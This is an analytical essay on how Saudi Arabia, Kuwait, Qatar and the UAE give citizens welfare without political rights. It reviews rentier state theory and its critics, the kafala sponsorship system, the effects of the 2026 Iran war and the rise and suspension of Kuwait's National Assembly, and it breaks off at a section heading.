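# The Gulf monarchies as a model of welfare without political rights for citizens

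## What do Gulf citizens receive, and what political rights do they lack?

Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are hereditary monarchies on the Arabian Peninsula that depend largely on exports of oil and natural gas. Their governments offer citizens secure public jobs, schooling, health care, help with housing and cheap energy, and do not tax their wages. Ruling families hold nearly all political power. Foreigners do most of the private-sector work but receive little of this welfare and have little political power. All four states belong to the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC), a six-member bloc that also includes Bahrain and Oman, and many statistics cover only the bloc as a whole.

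Economists call the money behind this arrangement rent. A state receives rent, mainly from abroad, for a resource or position it controls, not from taxing its people's work. In *A Theory of Everything for the Middle East Political Economy*, the economist Ziad Daoud says rent must come from outside the country, take little work to generate, and go mainly to the government. Income from oil exports meets all three conditions. So do the foreign earnings of sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds that Gulf governments have built mainly from oil and gas income. A state that lives mostly on rent from abroad is called a rentier state.

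The rentier bargain is an unwritten exchange in which citizens receive welfare and jobs and accept having little political power. Elbadawi and Makdisi (2020), in *The Sustainability of GCC Development Under the New Global Oil Order*, call it the "authoritarian bargain" and describe a formal model of it. In the model, a ruler who fears revolt can spend on public jobs and services or repress. Spending is the better strategy when rent per head is above a certain level, and rulers rely mainly on repression when it is lower. The model covers only the main strategy, and a rich ruler may well use both. The word "bargain" is a metaphor, since Gulf citizens never formally agreed to the exchange and have no obvious way to refuse it.

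### Jobs, services and subsidies

Oil money reaches households mainly through government jobs. Kuwait relies on these jobs the most. Argaam, a financial news outlet, reports that 83.6% of employed Kuwaitis work for the government and that public jobs pay 41% more than private ones. Pay and subsidies make up 79.5% of Kuwaiti state spending, while capital investment makes up 9.1%. The World Bank describes a dual labour market in Qatar, where nationals work largely in the public sector.

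Citizens held 83.5% of government jobs and 14.2% of private-sector jobs across the six Gulf states in 2022, according to official figures in The Times Kuwait's *Gulf nationals hold majority of government workforce at 83.5%*. The first figure is the share of government employees who are citizens, though some news outlets have misread it as the share of citizens who work for the government. A country could reach 83.5% even if many of its citizens worked in private firms.

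According to the Saudi Ministry of Finance's *Quarterly Budget Performance Report Q4 of FY 2025*, the government spent 574.5 billion riyals on its employees in 2025. This was 41% of all spending and equal to about 95% of that year's oil revenue of 606.5 billion. The government also paid households 99.3 billion in social benefits for sickness, unemployment, retirement and housing, and spent 35.9 billion on subsidies to producers and public companies. Broken down by purpose, the same spending included 212.5 billion for education and 278.9 billion for health and social development, sums that include the salaries of teachers and doctors.

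Qatar spends the same way. The Qatar Ministry of Finance's *Public Budget Statement for the Third Quarter of 2025* puts salaries at 34% of that quarter's spending and lists schools, hospitals and housing projects on citizens' land among its priority works.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) wants much of this support reduced. Its *Enhancing Resilience to Global Shocks* (2025) recommends that Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman and Saudi Arabia phase out energy subsidies and raise more revenue from sources other than oil and gas. To give later generations a fair share of the wealth, those four states need savings or new income worth about 6 to 18% of their non-oil economies. IMF staff also want the GCC governments to address the gap between public and private pay, which gives young citizens good reason to wait for a government job.

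### Taxes

None of the four states taxes income from wages. Saudi Arabia and the UAE charge value-added tax (VAT), a tax on consumption. Kuwait and Qatar do not, although the Gulf states had planned to introduce VAT across the region. In February 2026 the IMF was still urging Qatar to adopt it, Zawya reported. The UAE has also taxed company profits at 9% since June 2023. Daoud notes that taxes across the Gulf bring in less than 5% of gross domestic product, compared with about 25% in advanced economies and over 15% in emerging markets.

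That regional average does not show how taxation has changed in Saudi Arabia. Taxes of all kinds supplied 389 billion riyals in 2025, or 35% of state revenue, according to the Saudi Ministry of Finance. Three quarters of this came from taxes on goods and services, a category that covers VAT, excise duties and a levy on foreign workers. Saudi citizens pay VAT, so describing them as untaxed is no longer accurate.

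Governments have presented such measures carefully. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia's day-to-day ruler, described the new taxes as a way to recover money from foreigners and spend it on services and salaries for citizens. Daoud adds that Kuwait planned to raise fuel prices for foreign residents only.

### Oil and gas income per citizen

A rentier state can be more generous when it collects more rent per citizen. Qatar and Saudi Arabia differ widely on this measure, and public figures for 2025 allow a rough comparison.

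Qatar's finance ministry recorded oil and gas revenue of 42.5 billion Qatari riyals in the *Executive Summary The First Quarter of 2025*, 34.0 billion in the second-quarter summary, 43.4 billion in the third-quarter statement and 46.4 billion in the fourth-quarter summary. The total is 166.3 billion riyals, about $45.7 billion at the fixed exchange rate of 3.64 to the dollar. Al-Monitor (2024) puts the number of Qataris at roughly 380,000.

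The Saudi figure of 606.5 billion riyals is about $161.7 billion at 3.75 riyals to the dollar. *GCC* (2026), a table from the Gulf Labour Markets, Migration, and Population (GLMM) programme, gives a figure of 19.6 million Saudi citizens for mid-2024.

- Qatar: $45.7 billion ÷ 380,000 citizens ≈ $120,000 per citizen
- Saudi Arabia: $161.7 billion ÷ 19.6 million citizens ≈ $8,200 per citizen

Saudi Arabia earned three and a half times as much as Qatar but had about fifty times as many citizens, so Qatar earned about fifteen times as much per citizen. The number of Qatari citizens is the least certain figure in this calculation, because the government doesn't publish it. GLMM's *Qatar* estimates that there were 340,349 Qataris in 2020, which would raise Qatar's earnings per citizen to about $134,000.

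Governments do not pay these amounts directly to citizens. The same money pays for armies, roads and debt, and for services that foreigners use too. The gap between Qatar and Saudi Arabia still shows in their budgets. Qatar planned to spend 67.5 billion Qatari riyals on salaries in 2025, about two fifths of its oil and gas revenue, and its four quarterly deficits totalled only 8 billion. Saudi Arabia's government wage bill nearly equalled its oil revenue, and it borrowed 276.6 billion Saudi riyals to cover the year's deficit.

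A high income per head does not protect a country from a sudden loss of exports. Qatar's total revenue fell from 59.8 billion riyals in the second quarter of 2025 to 25.6 billion in the same quarter of 2026, the year of the Iran war (Qatar News Agency, 2026).

### Who chooses the rulers

Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy. The throne passes within the Al Saud family, and the king appoints the ministers and the members of the Consultative Council, which advises on laws. Voters elect no national officials, according to *Saudi Arabia* by Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties worldwide. Freedom House lists surveillance, the criminalisation of dissent and oil-funded public spending among the means by which the Saudi government stays in power.

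The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, each with its own hereditary ruler. The rulers choose the federal president from among themselves. In practice, Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate and the richest in oil, leads the federation. According to Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates* (2026), the country holds limited elections to a federal advisory body, but the rulers ultimately hold all executive, legislative and judicial authority.

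In Qatar the emir, from the Al Thani family, holds executive and legislative authority and ultimately controls the courts, according to Freedom House's *Qatar* (2026). The country briefly elected most of its Shura Council, a 45-member advisory body. The 2003 constitution provided for elections to 30 of the seats, but the government put them off until 2021. Only "original" citizens, whose families had settled in Qatar before 1930, could vote or stand, and the rule set off protests.

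The emir responded by ending elections to the council. In October 2024 he told the council that electoral competition among families and tribes could divide society, and three weeks later Qataris voted on constitutional amendments that made all 45 seats appointed. International IDEA's *Stability or Elections* gives a turnout of 84% and a yes vote of 90.6%. The amendments made Qataris more equal by opening the council and the cabinet to naturalised citizens and by removing an electoral right that only some Qataris had held. The emir played down the loss, saying that the council was "not a representative parliament in a democratic system" whether or not its members were elected. Elections to a municipal council continue.

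This vote is perhaps the closest any of these states has come to asking citizens whether they accept having little power. The result does not show whether voters agreed with the change or were being cautious, because the emir had proposed it himself, Qatar permits no parties that could have campaigned against it, and the process took three weeks. Consent is still a plausible explanation. International IDEA interprets the result as a sign of popular trust in the leadership, and BTI's *Qatar* (2026), a country report on political and economic change, suggests that many Qataris think they already have a kind of democracy in the majalis, gatherings where people discuss public matters.

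The UAE also bans parties. Freedom House scores trade union freedom 0 out of 4 in Saudi Arabia and 1 out of 4 in the other three states. Public criticism is dangerous. CIVICUS Monitor, which tracks civic freedoms, puts most Gulf states in its lowest category, "Closed", and reports that dozens of activists are in prison in Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Saudi authorities freed dozens of imprisoned social media users and activists between December 2024 and February 2025, but imposed travel bans on some of them and kept arresting others.

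The table gives Freedom House's ratings for 2025, from its 2026 edition. Higher numbers mean more freedom.

| State | Political rights (of 40) | Civil liberties (of 60) | Total (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| UAE | 5 | 13 | 18 |
| Qatar | 7 | 18 | 25 |
| Kuwait | 7 | 23 | 30 |

Freedom House rates all four as "Not Free". Kuwait's elected National Assembly could challenge the government until the emir dissolved it in 2024. Kuwait now has the same political rights score as Qatar.

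### Foreign workers and the kafala system

All of this concerns citizens, who are a minority in three of the four states. *National and Foreign Populations in GCC Countries* (De Bel-Air, 2025) estimates that foreigners made up 88% of residents in Qatar and 87% in the UAE in 2022. For 2024, GLMM puts the foreign share at 67.9% in Kuwait and 44.4% in Saudi Arabia.

Foreigners make up an even larger share of the workforce than of the population, because many citizens are children or do not work. Statista's *Distribution of the Gulf Cooperation Council countries workforce in 2020, by nationality* (2022) shows foreigners holding 95% of jobs in Qatar, the highest share in the bloc, and 76% in Saudi Arabia, the lowest. In the private sector, the foreign share reaches 99% in some Gulf states, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation.

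Most of these workers came under kafala, the sponsorship system that ties a foreign worker's legal residence to an employer. In its traditional form it works like this:

1. An employer obtains permission to hire someone from abroad and becomes that person's sponsor, or *kafil*.
2. The state issues a visa and a residence permit that are valid only for work with that sponsor.
3. A worker who wants to change jobs needs the sponsor's consent. In some states the worker also needs it to leave the country.
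4. If the worker walks out, the sponsor can report this to the authorities. The worker then loses the right to stay and risks arrest and deportation.
5. When the job ends, the worker must find a new sponsor or go home.

The system gives employers great power in ordinary disputes. A worker whose wages are months late can complain or quit, but may lose their residency for doing so. Long service does not normally lead to citizenship. The Migration Policy Institute notes that Gulf governments still classify foreigners as temporary workers.

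Several governments have loosened these rules. According to Al Majalla's *Qatar’s economic resilience and the road ahead*, Qatar introduced a minimum wage and abolished the "No Objection Certificate", which workers had needed from their employer to change jobs. In 2025 Saudi Arabia, the largest Gulf state, formally replaced kafala sponsorship with visas based on an employment contract, and it required employers to pay wages electronically so that officials can check them. But Freedom House found that some employers still withheld wages, including on major state-backed construction projects.

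Kuwait, by contrast, has tightened its controls on foreigners. Since July 2025, foreign workers have needed their employer's permission, given through a government website or app, to travel abroad. A law that took effect in January 2025 also lets the authorities deport foreigners on grounds as loose as public interest or morals, according to Freedom House's *Kuwait*.

Control over residence also protects citizens when the economy weakens. Muscat Daily reported that the GCC's unemployment rate was only 2.5% in 2025, which officials credit to national employment programmes. The World Bank's account of Qatar suggests another cause: when demand for labour falls, fewer foreigners come and more leave. A foreigner who loses a job and goes home is not counted as unemployed. De Bel-Air found that the number of foreigners in the Gulf fell by 4% between 2017 and 2018, after deportation campaigns and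 higher residence fees. It fell again during the COVID-19 pandemic, then grew by 7% between 2021 and 2022.

Citizenship itself is not fully secure. By late 2025 Kuwait had revoked the nationality of more than 50,000 people, on the grounds that they had obtained it by fraud or otherwise illegally. Kuwait does not allow dual nationality, so those who had given up another passport to become Kuwaiti had no other nationality, and Freedom House reports that many became stateless.

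## Does oil income explain why citizens have so little power?

The best-known answer is yes. According to rentier state theory, a government with income from abroad doesn't need to tax its people and so doesn't have to grant them a say. The theory concerns rulers who became rich before they had to bargain with anyone for revenue, and its supporters don't claim that oil destroys every democracy. Norway, for example, had elected governments long before it found oil in 1969 and still has them.

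### The classical argument

The Iranian economist Hossein Mahdavy gave the idea its modern form in a 1970 essay on Iran. He defined rentier states as countries that regularly receive large payments from foreign individuals, firms or governments. He was mainly concerned with development. Oil companies employed few Iranians and bought little from local firms, so oil money entered the economy mostly through the treasury. A government in this position could spend heavily without first making the rest of the economy more productive.

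Hazem Beblawi, an Egyptian economist, and Giacomo Luciani, an Italian political economist, extended the argument to politics in *The Rentier State* (1987), a collection they edited. Beblawi described a "rentier mentality", in which people come to see income as a result of luck or position and no longer as a reward for work. Luciani set out the political logic, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A "production state" lives on taxes, so it needs a growing economy and taxpayers who comply.
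2. Taxpayers want something in return, and a ruler who needs more revenue eventually has to offer them representation.
3. An "allocation state" receives most of its revenue from abroad. Luciani set the threshold at about 40%.
4. Such a state distributes money instead of collecting it. All it needs, Luciani wrote, is "an expenditure policy".
5. A citizen who is unhappy with his share does better by seeking a job or a contract for himself than by joining others to change the system.

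The link between taxes and representation is weaker than this argument implies. The political scientist John Waterbury objected in 1994 that Middle Eastern governments had often taxed heavily without facing demands for a parliament. Untaxed citizens may also care a great deal about how a government spends oil money, particularly if they think the oil belongs to them. The final step of the argument is more convincing because it doesn't depend on taxes, only on the government having enough favours to hand out.

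### The statistical evidence

Michael Ross, an American political scientist, tested the theory across 113 states in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data from 1971 to 1997. In simplified form, he estimated this equation:

democracy score = a + b₁ × (oil exports ÷ GDP) + b₂ × (other mineral exports ÷ GDP) + controls

Ross's controls included income per head, the Muslim share of the population and the country's own democracy score five years earlier. The oil and mineral figures were also from five years earlier. A negative b₁ therefore means that, among otherwise similar countries with the same starting score, the heavier oil exporters were less democratic five years later. Ross found that b₁ was negative, and the pattern was not confined to the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but farm exports did not.

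He proposed three explanations and found some support for each:

- The rentier effect: governments use low taxes and patronage to reduce pressure for democracy, and they can keep independent groups from forming.
- The repression effect: oil money pays for larger security forces.
- The modernization effect: oil makes a country richer without the changes in work and education that usually accompany growth and tend to produce demands for democracy.

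The modernization effect does not explain today's Gulf well, since most citizens live in cities and have had years of schooling. But much of the educated middle class works for the government, which may make it less independent than middle classes elsewhere.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the whole finding in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Ross had relied largely on differences between countries, which something other than oil might explain. Bad government can also make a country look dependent on oil by holding back the rest of its economy. Haber and Menaldo instead followed individual countries over time, in some cases from 1800, to see whether each became less democratic as its oil income rose. On average they found no such effect, and some of their estimates linked higher oil income to more democracy.

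Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied to Haber and Menaldo in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil, so governments had less to spend on buying loyalty. Then governments took over the industry. When Ross and Andersen let the effect of oil differ before and after about 1980, they found in Haber and Menaldo's own data that oil held back democracy in the later period.

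This reply seems persuasive for oil states in general, but it can't settle the Gulf case. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the emirates that formed the UAE had hereditary rulers before oil and still have them, so their democracy scores barely move. No dataset records what would have happened there without oil.

### Gray's late rentierism

In *A Theory of “Late Rentierism” in the Arab States of the Gulf* (2011), the political scientist Matthew Gray keeps the broad theory but considers it too simple for the Gulf since about 1990. He objects above all to the idea that rent makes a state independent of its society. Rulers cannot simply pay salaries and ignore public opinion, because they govern through relatives, merchants, tribal leaders, clerics and officials, all of whom have their own demands. In a separate chapter, *Political Economy Dynamics in the Arab Gulf States*, Gray calls Gulf elites "embedded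 in and reliant upon society".

Conditions had also changed. Oil prices were low for most of the 1990s while populations grew quickly, so governments had to provide for more young people with less money. Satellite television and the internet weakened official control of news. Gray adds globalisation, freer trade and investment, and the need to develop. Gulf governments responded with policies that the theory of the 1980s had not foreseen, and he sums up the result in seven features:

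1. A responsive but undemocratic state.
2. Openness to the world economy, with some protection left in place. Governments joined the World Trade Organization and opened free zones, for example, but long required most foreign firms elsewhere to take a local partner.
3. An active economic and development policy, where Luciani had seen a need only for spending.
4. An economy that is "energy-driven" and not "energy-centric". Oil and gas income and cheap fuel support other industries, such as aluminium and petrochemicals.
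5. "Entrepreneurial" state capitalism, in which governments own large companies but expect them to compete and make a profit.
6. Long-term thinking, as in national plans and sovereign wealth funds.
7. An active and innovative foreign policy. Qatar's work as a mediator is a good example.

Responsiveness matters most for the question of political power. In Gray's account, rulers follow public opinion, consult prominent people and adjust policy when discontent grows. They do this to stay in power, and citizens still can't remove them. A Gulf government may therefore respond quickly to a demand for housing but imprison someone who demands an elected prime minister.

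In early 2011, for example, when protests were toppling rulers in Tunisia and Egypt, King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia promised new spending that Gray puts at roughly $129 billion, about a quarter of the country's annual output at the time, to be spread over several years. The package bought goodwill with promises of 500,000 homes, a minimum wage for public employees and unemployment benefits. It also strengthened the security forces by promising 60,000 jobs in the Interior Ministry, which runs the police.

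Luciani's theory can explain the Saudi king's promises as a state buying quiet, while Gray sees a government that fears its society and has to react to it. The timing favours Gray, because the king made his first promises before any large protest had taken place in Saudi Arabia. But "responsive" is a loose term, because if concessions, consultation and repression all count as responses to society, it is hard to think of a government that is not responsive.

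Dubai has little oil left, yet its ruler is no more accountable than his neighbours. Gray argues that Dubai earns a new kind of rent. The government and companies close to the ruler control land, ports and business zones, and they profit when foreigners pay for access to the location and its easy rules. This argument fits land sales and licence fees better than it fits an airline, which has to employ thousands of people and win customers. Calling all of this income rent risks treating any successful state business as rentierism. Dubai has also relied on Abu Dhabi's oil wealth, borrowing $10 billion from it in December 2009 when a large state company could not pay its debts.

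Gray gives rent a smaller role than Luciani does. In Gray's account, rent still gives rulers money to co-opt people and some freedom from accountability, but history, social ties and the choices of particular rulers also shape Gulf politics.

### Ruling families

Libya and Iran both had oil income, but army officers overthrew King Idris of Libya in 1969 and a revolution overthrew the Shah of Iran ten years later. In *All in the Family* (1999), the political scientist Michael Herb contrasts these monarchies with the surviving Gulf monarchies and offers a rival to the oil explanation. He argues that the Gulf monarchies survive because whole ruling families, not only individual kings, control the state. The ruler's relatives usually run the interior, defence and foreign ministries and hold senior posts throughout the army and the administration.

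Members of the Gulf's ruling families command many of the people who would have to carry out a coup, which makes one difficult. Holding office also gives hundreds of princes or sheikhs a reason to defend the monarchy even when they dislike the monarch. They can replace him without bringing down the system, as the Al Saud did in 1964 and the Al Thani in 1995. King Idris of Libya and the Shah of Iran had no comparable family network in office.

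Herb explains the survival of these monarchies better than Luciani does, but his argument has exceptions too. Jordan and Morocco have kept their kings without family cabinets, and Oman's late Sultan Qaboos held the main ministries himself. In Saudi Arabia, Mohammed bin Salman has sidelined senior relatives since 2017 and detained some of them. This should weaken the monarchy if Herb is right, but it has survived so far. Oil and family rule also reinforce each other, because oil paid for the ministries that the families filled. Kuwait had both, along with a strong elected parliament, so the combination of oil and family rule doesn't determine how much power citizens have.

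### Do benefits buy political quiet?

The protests of 2011 reached Bahrain and Oman, where the classical theory would have predicted calm. Jessie Moritz's doctoral thesis, *Slick operators* (2016), which Gray supervised, examined opposition in those two countries and in Qatar. It draws on seven months of fieldwork and more than 130 interviews with royals, representatives, entrepreneurs, demonstrators and others. People who had joined street protests generally spoke of political rights and holding the state accountable rather than money. Even loyalists said they supported the government because it was responsive and because they shared an identity with the rulers.

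Interviews of this kind can't show how many people stayed at home to protect a government job. Protesters may also prefer to describe their motives as principled. In Oman, many demonstrators in 2011 did demand jobs and higher pay, and Sultan Qaboos promised 50,000 new posts. Moritz argues convincingly that such grievances arose because oil-funded development had left some citizens feeling that others were getting more. She concludes that rent remains critical to Gulf politics but isn't necessarily the dominant influence.

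Surveys also suggest that benefits do not reliably buy political support. If they did, better-off Sunnis and Shia alike should have been less critical of the government when the political scientist Justin Gengler surveyed Bahraini citizens in 2009. Gengler instead found that sect predicted political views better than economic circumstances did, as he reported in *Group Conflict and Political Mobilization in Bahrain and the Arab Gulf* (2015). Bahrain's Sunni monarchy rules a population with a probable Shia majority, so this result may not carry over to the UAE or Qatar. In Qatar, however, Jocelyn Sage Mitchell and Gengler found in *What Money Can't Buy* (2019) that even very rich citizens judged their situation partly by what others received, so a government can raise everyone's income and still create resentment.

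In *The New Rentierism in the Middle East*, Killian Clarke (2025) agrees that state benefits did not keep these societies quiet, and points to revolts in oil-rich Bahrain, Algeria, Libya and Iraq. Clarke argues that oil protects autocracy by paying for intervention abroad. In 2011 Saudi Arabia sent 1,000 soldiers and the UAE 500 police to Bahrain, whose security forces then cleared the main protest camp. The Gulf states also set up a $20 billion fund to help Bahrain and Oman counter dissent. In 2013 Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Kuwait pledged $12 billion to Egypt within about a week of a military coup against its elected president.

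Clarke counts ten major uprisings in the region in 2011 and 2019 and finds that oil-rich states intervened against democracy in nine. All ten failed, including Algeria's, the one without such intervention, so the count doesn't show that intervention caused the failures. He accepts that intervention mattered little in Tunisia. The case that it mattered in Bahrain is much stronger, so a monarchy can owe its survival partly to its neighbours' oil.

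### The Iran war of 2026

The theories differ most on what happens when rent stops. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 has come closer to testing this than anything in decades. Iranian missiles and drones hit airports, hotels and energy sites across the Gulf. The World Bank's *Middle East, North Africa, Afghanistan & Pakistan Economic Update* (2026) describes an effective blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for most Gulf oil and gas exports.

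Higher oil prices did little to help states that couldn't ship their oil. According to EconoTimes' *World Bank forecasts regional contraction as conflict cuts oil output* (2026), Gulf production fell from 26 million to 16 million barrels a day. The World Bank's forecasts for 2026 worsened sharply between April (Cabral, 2026, *World Bank expects Middle East economic growth to slow*) and October (EconoTimes, 2026).

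| Economy | April forecast for 2026 | October forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All six Gulf states | +1.3% | −4.3% |
| Qatar | −5.7% | below −20% |
| Kuwait | −6.4% | about −15% |

The World Bank expects much smaller declines of 2% in Saudi Arabia (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) and 1.6% in the UAE (Fitzgerald, *World Bank says Middle East economy to contract 2.1% in 2026*, 2026). These figures measure output, not rent. *Economic Insight Middle East*, published by the British accountants' institute ICAEW, comes closer to measuring rent. It forecasts that the Gulf's oil and gas sector will shrink by 26.9% in 2026 and grow by 25.9% in 2027, which would still leave the sector about 8% smaller than before the war.

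A fall in revenue doesn't necessarily reach citizens, because Gulf governments can draw on savings or borrow to keep paying salaries. Chatham House's *The Iran war is squeezing the Gulf’s plans for life after oil* (2026) reports heavy pressure on the reserves meant to fund the move away from oil exports. A lasting cut in benefits or a new tax on wages would be a much better test of the rentier bargain than a recession. Saudi Arabia cut public employees' allowances in 2016 and restored them seven months later amid public discontent. In 2020 it tripled VAT to 15% and ended a cost-of-living allowance, and no comparable reversal followed. The 2016 reversal seems to fit Gray's idea of a responsive state, but the lack of one after 2020 suggests that citizens will put up with more than Luciani's theory implies.

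During the war, governments have also relied on repression. Wehrey and Johnson (2026), in *The Iran War Is a Stress Test for Gulf States*, report 375 arrests in Abu Dhabi by early April for filming strike damage or publishing misleading information. Qatar had announced 313 arrests on similar grounds by early March. Qatar and Kuwait also detained journalists. The arrests in Abu Dhabi included people of various nationalities, so they are a poor measure of dissent among citizens, but they do show how little criticism or even news the authorities would allow. This makes public silence hard to interpret, since citizens may be content, frightened or rallying behind their rulers against a foreign attack.

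After three weeks of Iranian strikes, at least 23 civilians had died in the Gulf states, and 21 of them were foreigners. Wehrey and Johnson point out that foreigners make up just over half the region's population, and they blame the disproportionate deaths on the vulnerability that kafala creates. Builders and delivery drivers can't work from home, and some strikes hit workers' housing. This explanation is plausible, but the death toll is small, and the share of foreigners in it depends on where people died. In Qatar or the UAE, where almost nine in ten residents are foreigners, even random strikes would kill mostly foreigners.

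Wehrey and Johnson judged in April that none of this seriously threatened the monarchies' survival. The economic pressure has since grown. Gulf Times reported in *Middle East, North Africa and Pakistan GDP to contract 1.3% in 2026* (2026) that by late October the IMF expected every Gulf economy except Oman's to shrink in 2026, and that Yemen's Houthi movement, an ally of Iran, was firing missiles at Saudi Arabia. Even so, all the ruling families were still in power in early December.

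This counts against the view that lost rent quickly brings demands for political rights, but it doesn't refute the theory. The IMF assumes in its forecast that the conflict will ease in early 2027, and rulers with savings can wait for exports to recover. Gray expects the monarchies to avoid major political change as long as their wealth and state companies remain useful to them. A long war or a permanent fall in demand for oil could remove that condition. *The Twilight of Oil in an Age of Uncertainty* (Muasher et al., 2026) argues that the changing energy market already requires Middle Eastern states to rethink their domestic political settlements.

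## Why did Kuwait have a powerful parliament, and what happened to it?

Like other Gulf citizens, Kuwaitis lived on oil rent under a ruling family, but from 1963 they also elected a parliament that could force ministers out of office. The National Assembly never chose the government, and emirs closed it unconstitutionally three times, most recently in May 2024. Its history is the best evidence of how citizens of a rentier state use some political power.

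### What the Assembly could do

Under the 1962 constitution, the emir and the Assembly shared the power to make laws, but the emir appointed and dismissed the prime minister (text published by CYRILLA, an online legal database). Voters elected 50 deputies. Women gained the vote in 2005, and the first four women won seats in 2009 (Congressional Research Service, 2009).

Deputies could propose and amend laws, approve the budget and summon ministers for questioning, a procedure called interpellation. In *The Origins of Kuwait's National Assembly* (2016), Michael Herb gives most weight to their power to remove a minister after questioning, which took a simple majority of elected deputies. Bahrain requires two thirds of its lower house, and the other Gulf monarchies have no such vote. By 2016 Kuwait's deputies had never won one of these votes, but several ministers had resigned because they expected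 to lose.

The prime minister had more protection. Article 102, also in CYRILLA's text, sets out a longer procedure:

1. The Assembly votes that it cannot cooperate with the prime minister.
2. The emir either dismisses the prime minister or dissolves the Assembly.
3. If he dissolves it, voters elect a new Assembly.
4. If the new Assembly votes the same way about the same prime minister, he loses office. The emir then appoints the next one.

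Ministers also sat in the Assembly and could vote on laws, but not on no-confidence motions against a colleague. The constitution allowed up to 16 ministers, only one of whom had to be an elected deputy, so a full house had 65 members. A united cabinet could therefore pass a law with the votes of 17 other deputies. An opposition with 29 seats, as in 2024, could remove a minister but needed other votes to defeat a bill. This probably explains why deputies relied so heavily on interpellation.

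Kuwait's rulers found these powers hard to tolerate. They closed the Assembly from 1976 to 1981 and again from 1986 to 1992. The second closure came after the opposition had won a majority for the first time, forced out a minister from a family close to the Al Sabah and begun questioning other ministers.

### Merchants, the 1938 council and Iraq

Gray's 2011 paper on late rentierism mentions three likely reasons for Kuwait's unusually powerful parliament: the shared origins of its rulers and merchants, an elected council in 1938, and the threat from Iraq.

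Kuwait's leading merchant families came from the same group of clans as the Al Sabah, which migrated from central Arabia and founded the town in the eighteenth century. Kuwaitis often say that these clans chose the Al Sabah to rule. The political scientist Jill Crystal argued in 1990 that strong merchants set Kuwait apart from Qatar, where merchants were few and dependent on the ruler.

The argument that merchants explain Kuwait's strong parliament is weaker when Kuwait is compared with other Gulf ports. Herb cites a British gazetteer of 1908 that lists 34 steamer visits to Kuwait, 50 to Dubai and 65 to Manama in Bahrain. Dubai and Bahrain also had plenty of merchants, and neither has a strong parliament today. Kuwait's merchants had also lost much of their influence before oil. Mubarak al-Sabah, who ruled at the start of the twentieth century with nearly absolute power, built a customs house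 and taxed trade, so he no longer had to ask merchants for donations. This fits poorly with the idea that taxation leads to representation, since the power to tax freed Mubarak from having to bargain.

In 1938 merchants demanded a legislative council and got one, with support from the British agent and most of the ruling family. The council soon tried to take control of the oil revenue, and the British withdrew their support. In 1939 the ruling family helped the emir shut it down and took most of the senior government posts. Sean Yom, another political scientist, sees the crisis of the 1930s as the start of a lasting alliance between rulers and merchants. Herb replies that the crisis ended with the merchants shut out and two decades of family rule. The council still gave later reformers a precedent to cite. Dubai also had a council in 1938, but its ruler suppressed it within months.

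The timing fits the threat from Iraq much better. Kuwait became independent from Britain on 19 June 1961, and within a week Iraq's prime minister, Abd al-Karim Qasim, claimed it as Iraqi territory. The Soviet Union blocked Kuwait's admission to the United Nations. By late August the emir, Abdullah Salim al-Sabah, was preparing elections to a constitutional convention, and the first National Assembly followed in January 1963. An elected parliament made Kuwait look more like a nation than a family that owned an oil field. In July 1961 a delegation of Kuwaitis had toured Arab capitals to show that citizens supported the emir. Its report argued that letting citizens take part in government would deprive Kuwait's enemies of a weapon.

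The same thing happened a generation later. In early 1990 the emir replaced the closed Assembly with a National Council that had few powers. Iraq invaded that August. At a meeting in Saudi Arabia during the occupation, opposition leaders offered to support the exiled ruling family if it promised to restore the 1962 constitution. The American government, which was about to fight for Kuwait, also wanted to be able to talk about democracy there. The Assembly returned in 1992.

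Danger from abroad doesn't always have this effect. Rulers closed the Assembly in 1986 while Iran and Iraq were fighting near Kuwait's border, and the Iranian attacks of 2026 did not lead to its return. In Bahrain, fear of Iran has made the Sunni monarchy less willing to share power with the country's Shia majority. Iraq's claim was unusual because it challenged Kuwait's right to exist when the emir needed both his citizens and foreign governments to affirm that right.

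The emir's own views also mattered. When Abdullah Salim's son tried to raise the threshold for removing a minister to two thirds, the emir sided with the drafters who wanted a simple majority. Two thirds would have meant 34 of the 50 deputies, more than most oppositions could gather. Herb also thinks that demands from citizens were probably necessary. But other Gulf rulers faced similar demands and conceded much less, so Iraq seems to best explain why Kuwait's rulers gave way when they did.

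### What voters wanted

Herb compared Kuwait with the UAE in *A Nation of Bureaucrats* (2009). In most countries, voters have reason to want private business to grow, because it employs them and pays taxes that fund public services. Kuwait's private sector employed few voters and paid little tax, so deputies defended public jobs and pay, and many people saw the Assembly as an obstacle to private-sector growth. Citizens of the UAE had little say, so policy followed the interests of business owners and landowners, above all the ruling families. These owners gained directly from a diversified economy.

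Kuwaiti voters asked for debt relief, for example. In 2013, after years of pressure from deputies, the Assembly approved a plan to write off interest on loans that citizens had taken out before the 2008 financial crisis, at a cost of 744 million dinars (about $2.6 billion). Most of the established opposition had boycotted the previous election, which left an Assembly friendly to the government, but even this Assembly wanted the money spent. In January 2023 the cabinet resigned during another dispute over citizens' loans.

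Deputies also blocked government plans. In 2008 the government abandoned a $17.4 billion petrochemicals venture with the American company Dow Chemical after deputies threatened to question the prime minister about it, and Kuwait later paid Dow about $2.2 billion in damages. More recently, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Debt, Decree, and Development* (2025), the Assembly resisted VAT and cuts to public pay and subsidies. It also refused to renew the law that let the government borrow, which expired in 2017, so the state had to cover its deficits from a reserve fund. Deputies wanted to protect their voters' incomes, but they also feared that officials would misuse borrowed money and objected to taking on debt to pay salaries.

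Herb's account of what voters wanted is convincing, but it is harder to say how much of the economic gap between the two countries it explains. Dubai had little oil and had to find other income, while Kuwait had to rebuild after an invasion. Saudi Arabia had no elected parliament, yet it also depended heavily on oil for decades. Kuwaitis may also have been right to doubt Dubai's kind of growth, which relied on a very large foreign workforce and gave most of the profit to owners.

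### A parliament that could not govern

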